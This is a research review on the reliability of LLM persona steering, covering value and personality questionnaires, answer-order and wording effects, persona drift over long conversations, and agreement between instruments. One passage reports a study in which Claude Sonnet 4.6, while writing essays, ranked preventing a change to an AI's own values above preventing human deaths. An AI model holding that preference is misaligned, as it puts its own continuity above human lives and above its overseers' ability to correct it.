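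A shift of a fifth of the scale is large, but most of it seems to be common to all the targets. If so, it would have little effect on the ceiling on rank-order agreement. Some interaction may remain, because effects in the same direction can differ in size.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* flips the scale for half the answers to each question and converts them back before averaging. A preference for later options then raises one half and lowers the other, so it roughly cancels out. The split has to be even for each target separately. If one subgroup got the original order 70% of the time and another 30%, an order effect of 0.20 would create a false difference of 0.08 between them.

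An earlier study of simulated survey respondents, *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024), found that reversing the answer options affected some questions much more than others, and the researchers could not predict which order would bring the answers closer to real survey data. Such an interaction between answer order and question can distort a target's profile by raising its scores on some values relative to others, even if the targets keep their rank order on every value. A study of profile agreement may therefore need balanced answer orders even when a study of rank-order agreement might not.

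Schelb, Borin and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, found a different interaction, this time between the form and the model. They used a depression inventory with 21 questions, each with four answers numbered 0 to 3, and steered the models with names such as "Ms." or "Mr." plus a surname. For the inverted version they reversed the answers and renumbered them, so that a high number meant less depression, then converted the scores back. Scores fell for GPT-4o mini and Llama, far enough to change the severity category, but rose slightly for Qwen. Anyone comparing these models would have got a different result from each version. (Because the order and the numbering changed together, the experiment can't show which of them was responsible.)

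For someone comparing personas within GPT-4o mini, the same fall might be a shift shared by all the personas. But the names barely steered the models. Scores for male and female personas differed significantly only for GPT-4o mini, and even a small interaction would leave little reliability when the personas score that close together.

### Forward and reverse value personas

*Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, a Lancaster University study by Hyland, Newsham and Prince, steered a model much harder. It gave GPT-4o-mini a forward and a reverse persona for each of Schwartz's ten values. The forward persona had three trait words that affirm the value, such as freedom, creativity and independence for self-direction, and the reverse persona had three that negate it. Another persona was "a neutral individual". The model filled in the PVQ-RR 300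 times as each of the 21 personas, at temperature 1, with all 57 portraits in one prompt.

Every forward persona scored higher than the neutral one on the value it was meant to change, and every reverse persona scored lower. The reverse personas make this result more convincing, since a model that merely agreed with whatever it read would have scored high with both kinds of persona. The forward effect was smallest on tolerance, where unsteered GPT-4o-mini already averaged 4.95 out of 5 as Hyland and colleagues coded the answers, so the score could hardly rise.

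The personas also followed Schwartz's circle. Reversing self-direction or stimulation produced profiles close to those of the forward tradition, conformity and security personas, although the trait words were different. The profiles therefore do not seem to depend on one particular choice of words, but Hyland and colleagues did not test alternative words for the same persona, and they acknowledge that other descriptors could have led to other results.

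All 21 personas answered the same form, however. The experiment shows that the questionnaire separates the personas on that form but not whether they would keep their order on another. Hyland and colleagues did vary the form, but only for the unsteered model. They sent each portrait in its own prompt, put all of them in one prompt in the standard order, or put them in one prompt in shuffled order. They ran each arrangement 300 times, with these results for four of the 19 narrower values:

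| Value | Separate prompts: mean (alpha) | Standard order: mean (alpha) | Shuffled order: mean (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.50 (0.03) | 1.75 (0.95) | 2.01 (0.84) |
| Hedonism | 3.71 (0.00) | 2.87 (0.92) | 3.87 (0.86) |
| Benevolence (caring) | 4.47 (0.08) | 4.61 (0.75) | 4.87 (0.39) |
| Power (dominance) | 0.17 (0.00) | 1.06 (0.89) | 1.26 (0.77) |

Alpha is Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency across respondents. Hyland and colleagues took the near-zero alphas for separate prompts as a sign that the model needs surrounding context to answer coherently, and they chose the single prompt for the persona experiments partly for this reason. But the 300 "respondents" were 300 runs of one unsteered model, which differed only by chance. When each item has its own prompt, chance affects each answer independently, so alpha has to be close to zero however good the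 questionnaire is. In a single prompt, a high answer to one tradition item can raise the answer to the next. The 0.95 therefore measures how much chance variation carries over from item to item within a run. It does not measure how reliably the questionnaire separates personas, so using it in the ceiling formula would be a mistake.

Shuffling the portraits raised the mean hedonism score by one point, from 2.87 to 3.87, but raised the mean tradition score by only 0.26. The profiles from the standard and shuffled orders still correlate at 0.95 across all 19 values, because the differences between values are larger than these shifts. Such a change would barely reduce profile agreement, but it might reduce rank-order agreement if shuffling raised hedonism more for some personas than for others.

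The hedonism scores also show why repeating one form can't replace using several. Hyland and colleagues chose 300 runs because the averages had stabilised by then. The standard error of the 2.87 is about 0.04, so another 300 runs in the standard order would give almost the same figure, still a full point below the result for shuffled portraits. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends dozens of samples for each question, which reduces chance variation but doesn't remove an effect that recurs in every sample.

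The wording of the portraits also affected the scores. Compared with gender-neutral wording, feminine pronouns significantly changed 8 of the 19 scores and masculine pronouns changed 5. The largest effect came from masculine wording, which lowered power (dominance) by about 0.9 standard deviations, whereas the forward power persona raised the same score by about 9. Wording is unlikely to change how personas this extreme rank very often, but it could easily change the ranking of simulated customers who differ from one another a tenth as much. Testing this would require giving every persona several wordings and item orders.

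### Rewording the instructions

Huang and colleagues compared how wording affected scores on a questionnaire and on scenarios, mostly with unsteered models. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), they gave ten leading models the PVQ-40 and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each question offered four actions that expressed different values. Five language models each rewrote the instructions. Across the five versions, the variation in scores was 9.3% of the average score for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios.

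These results don't show that scenarios are the more reliable instrument. The percentages depend on how the researchers number the answers. If the average answer is 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, a variation of 9.3% is 0.37 points. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 5 lowers the average to 3 and raises the percentage to 12.4%. The scenario scores also average over far more questions, and the five versions changed only the instructions, not the dilemmas.

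A more serious problem is that the ten models hardly differed in the scenarios. Their profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, compared with above 0.85 for most pairs on the questionnaire. Such small differences can make reliability low even when there is little noise. For example, the models might choose an action that expresses benevolence 15% of the time on average, with a true standard deviation between models of 0.3 percentage points. Wording noise of 2.5% of that average would be 0.375 percentage points, giving a reliability of 0.39. A questionnaire with noise of 0.37 points and a true standard deviation of 0.6 points would have a reliability of 0.72. The scenario scores would change less with rewording but rank the models less reliably.

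Huang and colleagues averaged each model's questionnaire and scenario profiles over the five wordings and found an average correlation of only 0.32 between the two. Variation of a few percent between wordings is too small to explain this low profile agreement, because scores differ much more between values than between models.

One part of the study steered four of the models by asking each to answer as a person who strongly holds a given value. The share of questions on which the model picked the matching action varied by only 1.7% across the five wordings. This is encouraging, but the models could still have failed on different questions under each wording. A larger change in the steering prompt had more effect. When Gemini was asked to play a person who holds the value, instead of selecting the action that best reflects it, its accuracy fell by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement.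 The fall was uneven across values, so some of the effect of the wording depended on which value was the target.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, came closer to measuring reliability by comparing the noise with the differences between models. They gave 12 unsteered models ten questions from large international values surveys, using 30 versions of the system prompt. The versions combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling the model to answer as an ordinary human being. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation over repeated runs to the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and its median was 0.87.

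These ratios allow a rough estimate of reliability. If every model had a ratio of 0.87 on some question, the reliability of a single answer would be about 1 / (1 + 0.87²), or 0.57. That is probably too low, because adding two standard deviations overstates the combined noise, and because the variation over prompts includes shifts common to all the models. A combative tone moved the models an average of 0.51 units toward the secular end of a widely used map of cultural values. But changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11, so much of the effect was an interaction between tone and model.

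Averaging over forms helps only if the forms measure the same thing, and a badly chosen paraphrase can add noise that the original instrument did not have. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused to answer the survey's own question about how important God is. With that paraphrase, the question's median ratio was 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

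Steering toward a culture may be unreliable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's apparent cultural values are stable across evaluation designs, whether they carry over from one set of issues to another, and whether prompts can reliably steer them. Nguyen and Ahmad report that the five leading models in that study failed all three tests, but object that Khan and colleagues treat instability as a single phenomenon. The ceiling on agreement between instruments depends on whether a change of format shifts the scores of all the steered cultures equally or changes their order.

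The way a researcher reads the answer off the model matters as well. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three methods. One takes the probability that the model assigns to each answer's label, such as "A". Another uses the probability of the whole answer, including its text. The third lets the model write an answer many times and counts how often each option appears. Scores from all three varied widely after changes to the prompt and answer format that left the meaning alone, though the whole-answer method was the most robust. (Companies that offer models only through an online service seldom reveal the probabilities it needs.)

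Shen and colleagues also steered the models with demographic descriptions, but this had little effect on the models' written answers. Weak steering lowers reliability, so a study that relies on written answers and demographic prompts is likely to have a low ceiling on agreement between instruments, even if its questionnaire is no noisier than others.

### Stable rankings with moving scores

GYROval seems to support the opposite conclusion. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 unsteered models 224 two-option scenarios and scored how often each model chose the emancipative option over the obedient one, or the secular option over the sacred one. The scenarios put the model in four roles, in which it gave advice, acted as an agent, chose on someone's behalf or judged someone else's behaviour. The average share of emancipative and secular choices was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when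 they judged behaviour. Yet the models' rankings in different roles agreed significantly better than chance.

Both findings can hold because much of the shift was common to most models, which chose the emancipative or secular option more often when judging than when acting. The models' overall shares also ranged from 0.551 to 0.839, far enough apart for those at the extremes to keep their ranks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales.

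Models in the middle of the ranking often changed position between roles. On the emancipative scale, T-lite ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another. The average rank correlation between two roles was 0.65 on that scale and 0.35 on the secular one. Because each role had its own scenarios, even perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.80 and 0.56. If roles are treated as interchangeable, the observed values of 0.65 and 0.35 roughly estimate the reliability of a score from a single role. They are better than chance but low enough to severely limit agreement with another instrument.

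The result also doesn't contradict the experiments on wording, because Didenko and colleagues used one prompt template and one answer order throughout while varying the role, topic, language and temperature. They cite a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases that produced nearly opposite or at least negatively correlated rankings of the models. Each role's score also averages 28 scenarios per scale, which removes much of the noise that Nguyen and Ahmad found in single questions.

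The fixed answer order may have made the rankings look more stable than they are. Didenko and colleagues could identify the emancipative or secular option automatically in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them. A model with Llama-3-8B's preference for the second option would appear emancipative and secular in every role, so its high rank would be perfectly stable but partly an artefact of the answer order. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but its sample and effect sizes are missing from their records. They plan to repeat part of the study with balanced orders.

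Presenting a two-option item in both orders doubles the number of runs unless the researcher repeats each order fewer times. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared swapping the order with adding repeats, using the same total number of runs. Swapping the order instead of adding repeats raised an agreement score from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. These gains are small but required no extra runs. The case for swapping is stronger at temperature zero, where most of GYROval's 30 repeats per item returned the same choice. Half of the 30 could have used the opposite order with almost no loss of precision.

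## Experiments that put the steered model in different conversations

In ordinary use, a question about values usually comes up after conversation about something else, and that conversation can change a steered model's answers just as a rewording can. Kovač and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of this effect. Their results are especially useful for estimating the ceiling on agreement between instruments because they correlated the scores of whole sets of personas, whereas many later studies report only how much the scores changed.

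### Tolkien's characters after a short chat

Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models from six families, the newest from January 2024. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books, including Gandalf and Sauron, and 50 real people, including Mother Teresa and Stalin. A second copy of the model played a human user, whose first message set one of five topics: a joke, a poem, a grammar check, the Battle of Hastings or a game of chess. After the two copies had exchanged three more messages, the researchers inserted an item from the PVQ-40 as the user's next message.

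For each value, they correlated the personas' scores after one topic with their scores after another, then averaged over all pairs of topics and all ten values. The result estimates the reliability of a score taken after a single conversation. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct did best, with 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B scored 0.24 for the characters and 0.46 for the real people, so a model can simulate one population much more reliably than another. The two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 and 0.20 for the characters.

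For two instruments as reliable as Mixtral's questionnaire scores for the characters, the ceiling on their correlation would be 0.43, and even that may be too high. The questionnaire's wording never changed, and each correlation seems to have compared topics under the same random answer order, so the figure probably leaves out most of the noise from wording and answer order. It also depends on which topics were chosen. When Kovač and colleagues added nine more contexts, some with much longer opening messages, Mixtral's average correlation fell to 0.33, and the longest openings gave the lowest correlations.

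For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite two long-term studies of people, in which the rank-order correlation was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. They point out that this comparison favours the models, since a person's values should change less over a few messages about chess than over eight years of early adulthood.

### Drift toward one profile

Longer conversations made the ranking of the characters much less stable. With Mixtral, the correlation between topics fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while profile agreement stayed high. The correlation changed little after the 35th message.

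Reliability can fall because the measurements have become noisier or because the characters being measured have become more alike. The characters' profiles drifted toward the one Mixtral produces with no persona and no conversation. This points to the second explanation, because more noise alone would have made the profiles less like any fixed profile. Kovač and colleagues conclude that the model gradually ignores the instruction to play a character.

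Partial convergence between the characters is enough to lower reliability this much. If the total variance after three messages is set at 1.00, then 0.42 is stable and 0.58 is noise. If the noise stays at 0.58, the stable variance has to shrink to 0.11, about a quarter of what it was, to bring the reliability down to 0.16. For that, each character need only move about halfway toward the average. The characters could still differ in sensible ways, with Sauron prizing power more than Gandalf does, but a single score would be a poor guide to most of the smaller differences. Two instruments with this reliability, both given after 43 messages, could be expected to correlate at no more than 0.16.

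Kovač and colleagues also compared the order of the characters after each conversation with their order when the questionnaire came straight after the persona instruction. The orders after two different conversations resembled each other less than either resembled the original order, so each conversation seems to disturb the order in its own way. Averaging over conversations can help remove this noise, because disturbances that differ between conversations tend to cancel.

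### Values on the questionnaire and coins for a beggar

Kovač and colleagues also tested how the same characters behaved. In each of 100 versions of the test, a different poor hobbit, elf, dwarf, human or orc asks for money, and the character chooses how many of ten silver coins to give. The researchers expected characters who scored high on benevolence and universalism to give more, and those who scored high on power and achievement to give less. The more stable models showed this pattern, but weakly. For Mixtral, the correlation between benevolence and donations was just under 0.3.

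Mixtral's donations had a reliability across topics of only 0.31. Since the questionnaire's reliability was 0.43, the highest correlation we could expect to observe between the two is √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. If the observed correlation was 0.29, the implied true correlation is 0.79. On this reading, the characters who profess benevolence are mostly the ones who donate, and the observed correlation is weak because the measurements are unreliable.

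That reading has a serious problem. Kovač and colleagues compared benevolence and donations after the same conversation, such as a chat about grammar. If the chat made Gandalf sound unusually kind, it could have raised both scores, and that shared error would inflate the correlation. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this shared error.

| Assumed correlation between the errors | Implied true correlation |
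|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 |

If the two instruments' errors correlated at 0.3, near-agreement would become a weak relation. The experiment already has the data to settle this, because each character answered both instruments after all five topics. Correlating benevolence after the grammar chat with donations after the chess chat would remove any error that comes from sharing a topic.

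The estimate is also rough because the reliability of 0.43 is an average over ten values. If benevolence alone had a reliability of 0.60, the ceiling would be 0.43 and the implied true correlation 0.67. If its reliability were 0.30, the ceiling would be 0.305 and the implied true correlation 0.95.

Averaging scores over the five topics would help more than any correction. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages would have a reliability of 0.79 for the questionnaire and 0.69 for the donations, which would double the ceiling on agreement between the two from 0.37 to 0.74.

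Two other tasks show how much the ceiling depends on the behavioural test. In one, a character who finds a bag of gold labelled with its owner's name decides whether to return it. No model's choices had a reliability above 0.16, so even with Mixtral's questionnaire scores the ceiling could not exceed 0.26. In the other, the real people decided how much time to give to prayer and other religious practices. Mixtral's choices there had a reliability of 0.67, higher than its questionnaire scores, which would put the ceiling at 0.58. Kovač and colleagues related values only to donations, but comparing tradition scores with time spent on religion would have been a fairer test of whether the questionnaire predicts behaviour.

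### Newer models and a second questionnaire

The same research group, the Flowers Team, has since applied a harder version of the test to newer open models in its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. The leaderboard uses 50 new personas and longer openings, including Reddit posts, with contexts of up to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the original experiment, all the personas discussed the same topic, so a topic that raised everyone's tradition score by half a point would leave the differences between personas unchanged. On the leaderboard, each persona gets a different post, so a post that raises tradition affects only one persona and adds noise to the comparison.

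Mixtral, the best model in the original study, scores 0.28 on this test, but Flowers Team lists scores of about 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The choice of model can therefore raise the ceiling on agreement between two equally reliable instruments from 0.28 to about 0.81. Newer or larger models don't always score higher. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scores 0.10, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores 0.68, below the 0.74 of the 32-billion-parameter version. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

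The leaderboard also includes the SVS, in which the personas rate abstract values instead of portraits. It would be useful to know whether the PVQ agrees with the SVS as well as it agrees with itself across conversations, but Flowers Team's tables don't include that figure. Each model's page shows the correlations between conditions only as an image.

Even with the figure, a low correlation would be hard to explain. The personas take the SVS only once, without a conversation, so there is no second set of scores to estimate its reliability from. The low correlation could come from noise in the SVS scores or from a real difference between rating "respect for tradition" and rating a portrait of a traditional person. A second SVS session after a conversation would be enough to separate these two explanations.

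Some evidence suggests that the SVS is the weaker instrument for phi-4. Flowers Team tests how well the items group under the values they are meant to measure, using an index on which 0.90 is the usual minimum for an acceptable fit. Without a conversation, the PVQ scores 0.83 and the SVS only 0.56. The PVQ's fit falls to 0.75 after the shortest Reddit posts and 0.15 after the longest. Phi-4 is among the least stable models on the list, so more stable models may well not show the same gap between the instruments.

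### Self-reports that hold while behaviour fades

A conversation can affect one instrument much more than another. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) steered seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. This trait is clinical, not a value, but the design applies directly to values. Each model described its working day over 18 turns while a neutral partner asked simple follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item questionnaire about its symptoms, and three of the seven models, acting as observers, rated the symptoms visible in what it had written. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

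| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but the personas became less distinct in their writing. Observer ratings of the high persona also became more scattered, with the standard deviation rising from 2.5 to 3.9. If all variation among runs of the same persona counts as noise, the means and standard deviations give a rough estimate of reliability. This estimate stays at about 0.92 for the self-reports but falls from 0.88 to 0.75 for the observer ratings, which lowers the maximum agreement between the two measures from 0.90 to 0.83.

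That ceiling is still high because the personas range from almost no symptoms to severe ones. If they were a quarter as far apart and the noise were the same, the ceiling would be 0.38 at turn 6 and 0.26 at turn 18. Ordinary users differ much less than these three personas, so a study of them would have ceilings closer to these lower values.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline besides a fading persona. The conversation may have moved to subjects where the symptoms had little chance to appear, or the bland partner may have given the model little to react to. The raters may also judge long texts differently from short ones, and their agreement with one another fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The self-reports may be steady simply because the persona description is still in the prompt when the model fills in the questionnaire, so the model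 can consult it each time.

They also report that the persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports across separate conversations and the wording of the persona prompt for only 0.5%. The second figure understates how much wording mattered, because the statistical model had one wording effect for all the personas and so could not capture changes in opposite directions. When the prompt described the persona in ordinary prose instead of numerical ratings, the moderate persona's average rose from 15.1 to 21.1, while the high persona's fell slightly, from 30.1 to 28.2.

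Self-reports can also drift within a conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found that scores varied by only 2–4% between separate conversations for five of six models. But in four of the five models tested over a longer conversation, the simulated patients' scores on a symptom questionnaire rose during nine neutral exchanges. An experiment that started a new conversation for each measurement would have missed this rise.

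### More than a hundred rounds

In the experiment with Tolkien's characters, two copies of one model talked to each other, so each could have caused the other to drift. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this by taking the user's messages from fixed lists. Seven models played eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, to measure the effect of length without generating a new dialogue for every question.

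The characters' Big Five personality scores moved away from the ones they were supposed to have and toward those of the same model without a persona. The drift was stronger when the user asked for help than when the user asked about the character. By the end of the dialogues, an automatic search found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from those of the model without a persona. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted measurably. All the dialogues fit well within the models' context windows, so the persona instruction was still part of the input.

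Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not correlate the characters' scores across dialogues, so their study provides no reliability estimate. But characters that all approach the same default must also approach one another, which reduces the variance that reliability depends on. Their study also shows why it is risky to estimate the ceiling on agreement from one kind of conversation. A questionnaire would probably look more reliable after an interview about the character's life than after an hour of talking about recipes.

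*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a direction in the internal state of unsteered models that separates their usual assistant persona from other roles. Conversations about philosophy and therapy most often moved the models away from the assistant persona, while coding left them nearly unchanged. Together, the two studies suggest that practical tasks pull a model toward its default persona and personal or reflective talk pulls it away. If so, a steered model may keep its steered persona longer in some conversations because their subject also moves it away from the default.

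### The same question inside a different task

The context can also be the task the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five unsteered models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

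Some of the choices were between countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture. With Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. The temperature result is about what chance would produce at the usual significance threshold. Context clearly mattered more than wording here, but the percentage of significant tests depends on how many choices went into each test, so it can't be converted into a reliability estimate.

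Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between 50 outcomes, from nuclear war to receiving a dollar, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model in each task. The rankings from two tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The correlation was still high because it mostly reflects large gaps between outcomes. For example, every model puts preventing a death far above a small sum of money. Among the outcomes that concern human lives in different regions, the average correlation was 0.88, and the lowest for any pair of tasks was 0.42, with Qwen3-30B. As with value profiles, models can be consistent on the obvious differences but not on the ones a researcher cares about.

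Some of those disagreements are important. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

A smaller experiment by Trhlik and colleagues measured something closer to rank-order agreement. They had nine unsteered models write free text in the five contexts and ranked the models on emotions and personality traits. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among the five rankings, averaged 0.66, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58 between two contexts. The models differed very little in absolute terms, so even small effects of context could reorder them. Steered models that differ more from one another should keep their order better across contexts.

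### When a change with context is error

Trhlik and colleagues argue that effects like these follow a pattern and so are not noise. Every model shifted toward countries of the Global South when writing a video script and toward those of the Global North when it had no task, compared with its own average over the five contexts. On this view, a bare question is also a context, so removing the task doesn't reveal the model's real preferences.

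Psychology gives another reason to accept such changes. People's traits vary somewhat with where they are and what has happened to them, so a simulated person who answered identically before and after losing a job would be a poor simulation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) based *PTCBENCH* on this idea. They told four models and two agent systems that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just been through one of six events, such as a marriage or a divorce, and then gave them a standard Big Five questionnaire. When unsteered GPT-4o-mini was told it had just divorced, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. The direction of these changes is believable, but they are probably too large, since the human studies they cite found much smaller ones. However, they could compare the models only with published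 averages.

One reason to treat a change as error is that someone who steers a model toward tradition wants it to value tradition whatever the user talked about earlier. If the tradition persona scores lower on tradition than the power persona after a chess game, the steering has failed for that purpose, even if the game has the same effect every time. Whether a regular change counts as error therefore depends on the claim being made. The effect of a video script is error if the claim covers any writing task, but part of the result if the claim is about video scripts.

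A simulated person's scores should change when the context changes the person, but not when it changes only the conversation. Telling the model that its character has just divorced creates a new steering target, while a user mentioning their own divorce or asking for a recipe does not. Drift toward the model's default is the clearest error, since nothing in the description of HAL 9000, for example, implies that he becomes more like a helpful assistant with every request.

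Even when the target has changed, some of the change in scores may be drift. Yu and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-4o-mini steered to high, medium or low levels of each trait. After a divorce, neuroticism rose by as much as 6.2 points in the calm personas, which makes sense. But it fell by 2.7 points in the anxious ones, and it is hard to see why a divorce would calm an anxious person. Extraversion fell by 3.3 points in the outgoing personas and rose by 0.7 in the reserved ones. On both traits, the extreme personas moved toward the middle. This could be because the personas weakened, or because the anxious ones already scored 55 out of 60 and had little room to go up, and neither would be a realistic response to divorce.

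Researchers can separate adaptation from drift by writing down beforehand how each persona should respond to the event and counting only the predicted part of the change as adaptation. They still have to measure the remaining variation. In a study of recently divorced people, for example, they can describe the divorce in several ways and see how much the personas' order changes between descriptions. The questionnaire and the dilemmas should then follow different descriptions, so that an odd phrase in one description can't push both scores in the same direction.

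## Experiments that measure the same model with several instruments

A researcher needs the correlation between two instruments and the reliability of each to tell whether they really disagree about a steered model. Several teams have measured such correlations, but few have measured both reliabilities. Their studies still help explain the disagreement because they vary the strength of the steering, how the model is given the target, or the scorer used for its free text.

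### Three instruments for each persona

Zhang and colleagues studied user simulators, models that play the user so that developers can test an assistant. A developer usually knows a real user only from a short chat, and so has no personality scores to check the simulation against. They proposed checking a persona's description of itself against its behaviour instead. In addition to their 75 public figures and fictional characters, they built 200 personas from single conversations between anonymous users and chatbots, half from the WildChat collection and half from LMSYS. Each of four models played every persona, filling in an 18-item questionnaire, choosing actions in 30 scenarios and answering 18 open questions.

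The rank-order correlations below are averages over six personality traits, the four models and several ways of describing each persona.

| Personas | Questionnaire and scenarios | Questionnaire and free text |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people and characters | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| WildChat users | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| LMSYS users | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Free text agreed less with the questionnaire than scenario choices did, for every trait in every set of personas. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the model that judged the text. When they tried two other judges, the correlations differed by only 0.019 on average. But that doesn't show the judges are reliable, because equally noisy judges would produce similar correlations even if they disagreed about individual answers.

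Test length probably matters too. Each trait has five scenarios but only three open questions. If five scenarios have a reliability of 0.80, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.71 for three, and the correlation with the questionnaire would fall from 0.80 to 0.75. That drop is about half the gap between scenarios and free text for the famous personas.

We can't calculate a ceiling from this study. Zhang and colleagues gave the questionnaire five times and report how much the rounds differed, but they don't calculate a reliability from this. The personas went through the scenarios and the open questions only once. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.95. The published figures would then fit a free-text reliability of either 0.55 or 0.90. At 0.55, the ceiling is 0.72, and the observed 0.71 means that the two instruments agree almost perfectly. At 0.90, the ceiling is 0.92, and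 the implied true correlation is only 0.77.

### The multitrait-multimethod test

Two instruments can correlate highly only because some personas answer everything more favourably than others. Such personas will differ on every trait and every instrument, so the instruments will correlate whatever they measure. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this, the multitrait-multimethod test, which compares several traits measured by several methods. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their six traits and three instruments.

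Take assertiveness, measured by the questionnaire and by the scenarios. The test has three requirements:

- The correlation between the two assertiveness scores is significantly above zero.
- It is higher than the correlation between assertiveness on one instrument and a different trait, such as productiveness, on the other.
- It is higher than the correlation between assertiveness and a different trait on the same instrument.

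The last requirement is usually the hardest to meet, because two traits measured by the same instrument share that instrument's quirks.

For the famous personas, Zhang and colleagues ran 360 such tests, covering every combination of trait, instrument pair, model and description. The scores met the first requirement in 99% of tests, the second in 79% and the third in 71%. They met all three in 68%, compared with 75% for the WildChat personas and 63% for the LMSYS ones. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. Creative imagination did worst, meeting the second requirement in 33% of tests and the third in 18%.

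Creative imagination may fail partly because it really overlaps with intellectual curiosity, which belongs to the same broad trait. Noise can also cause a failure. If creative imagination has a reliability of 0.9 on the questionnaire and 0.4 in free text, its two scores will correlate at 0.60 even if both measure exactly the same thing. If curiosity also has a reliability of 0.9 on the questionnaire and truly correlates with creative imagination at 0.7, the two questionnaire scores will correlate at 0.63, which is higher than 0.60, so the test fails. We would again need the reliabilities to interpret a failure. A version of the test for values would have the same difficulty with neighbours on Schwartz's circle, such as self-direction and stimulation, which should correlate however well we measure them.

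A pass rules out a single response style that moves all the traits together, but not a separate error for each trait. If a prompt describes someone as very assertive and rather unproductive, a model can reproduce both traits on all three instruments and pass easily.

### Why agreement rises when the prompt states the traits

Zhang and colleagues described each famous persona to the models in five ways. Profile agreement between self-report and behaviour depended heavily on the description.

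| Description | Profile agreement |
|---|---|
| Name and a statement of the persona's traits | 0.92 |
| Name only | 0.85 |
| Encyclopedia passages, without the name | 0.81 |
| Summary of the persona's quotations, without the name | 0.81 |
| The quotations themselves, without the name | 0.74 |

One explanation is that stating the traits spreads the scores out. A model that has to guess someone's traits from quotations may guess close to average for all of them. If noise alone limits agreement, the true variance is 2.8 times the error variance at a correlation of 0.74 and 11.5 times at 0.92. With the same amount of error, each persona's true scores would have to spread about twice as widely across the six traits to raise the correlation from 0.74 to 0.92, which is quite plausible.

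The other explanation is that the model repeats the prompt's wording on all three instruments. If the prompt describes a character as highly assertive, the model can tick "strongly agree", pick the assertive action and write an assertive anecdote without inferring anything else about the character.

The result for names alone favours the first explanation, because a name contains no trait words but still accounts for 0.11 of the 0.18 rise from 0.74 to 0.92. Presumably the models learned about these characters in training and produce more distinct profiles for them when given their names.

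The results for creative imagination suggest the opposite. The rank-order correlation between questionnaire and scenarios was 0.91 when the prompt stated the traits and between 0.48 and 0.59 with the other four descriptions. For spread alone to explain this difference, the personas would have to be about three times as far apart when the prompt stated the traits. If their standard deviation was 0.7 without the statement, it would have to be at least 1.86 with it, close to the maximum of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. An echo of the stated traits seems likely for creative imagination, which quotations and encyclopedia articles may not reveal very clearly.

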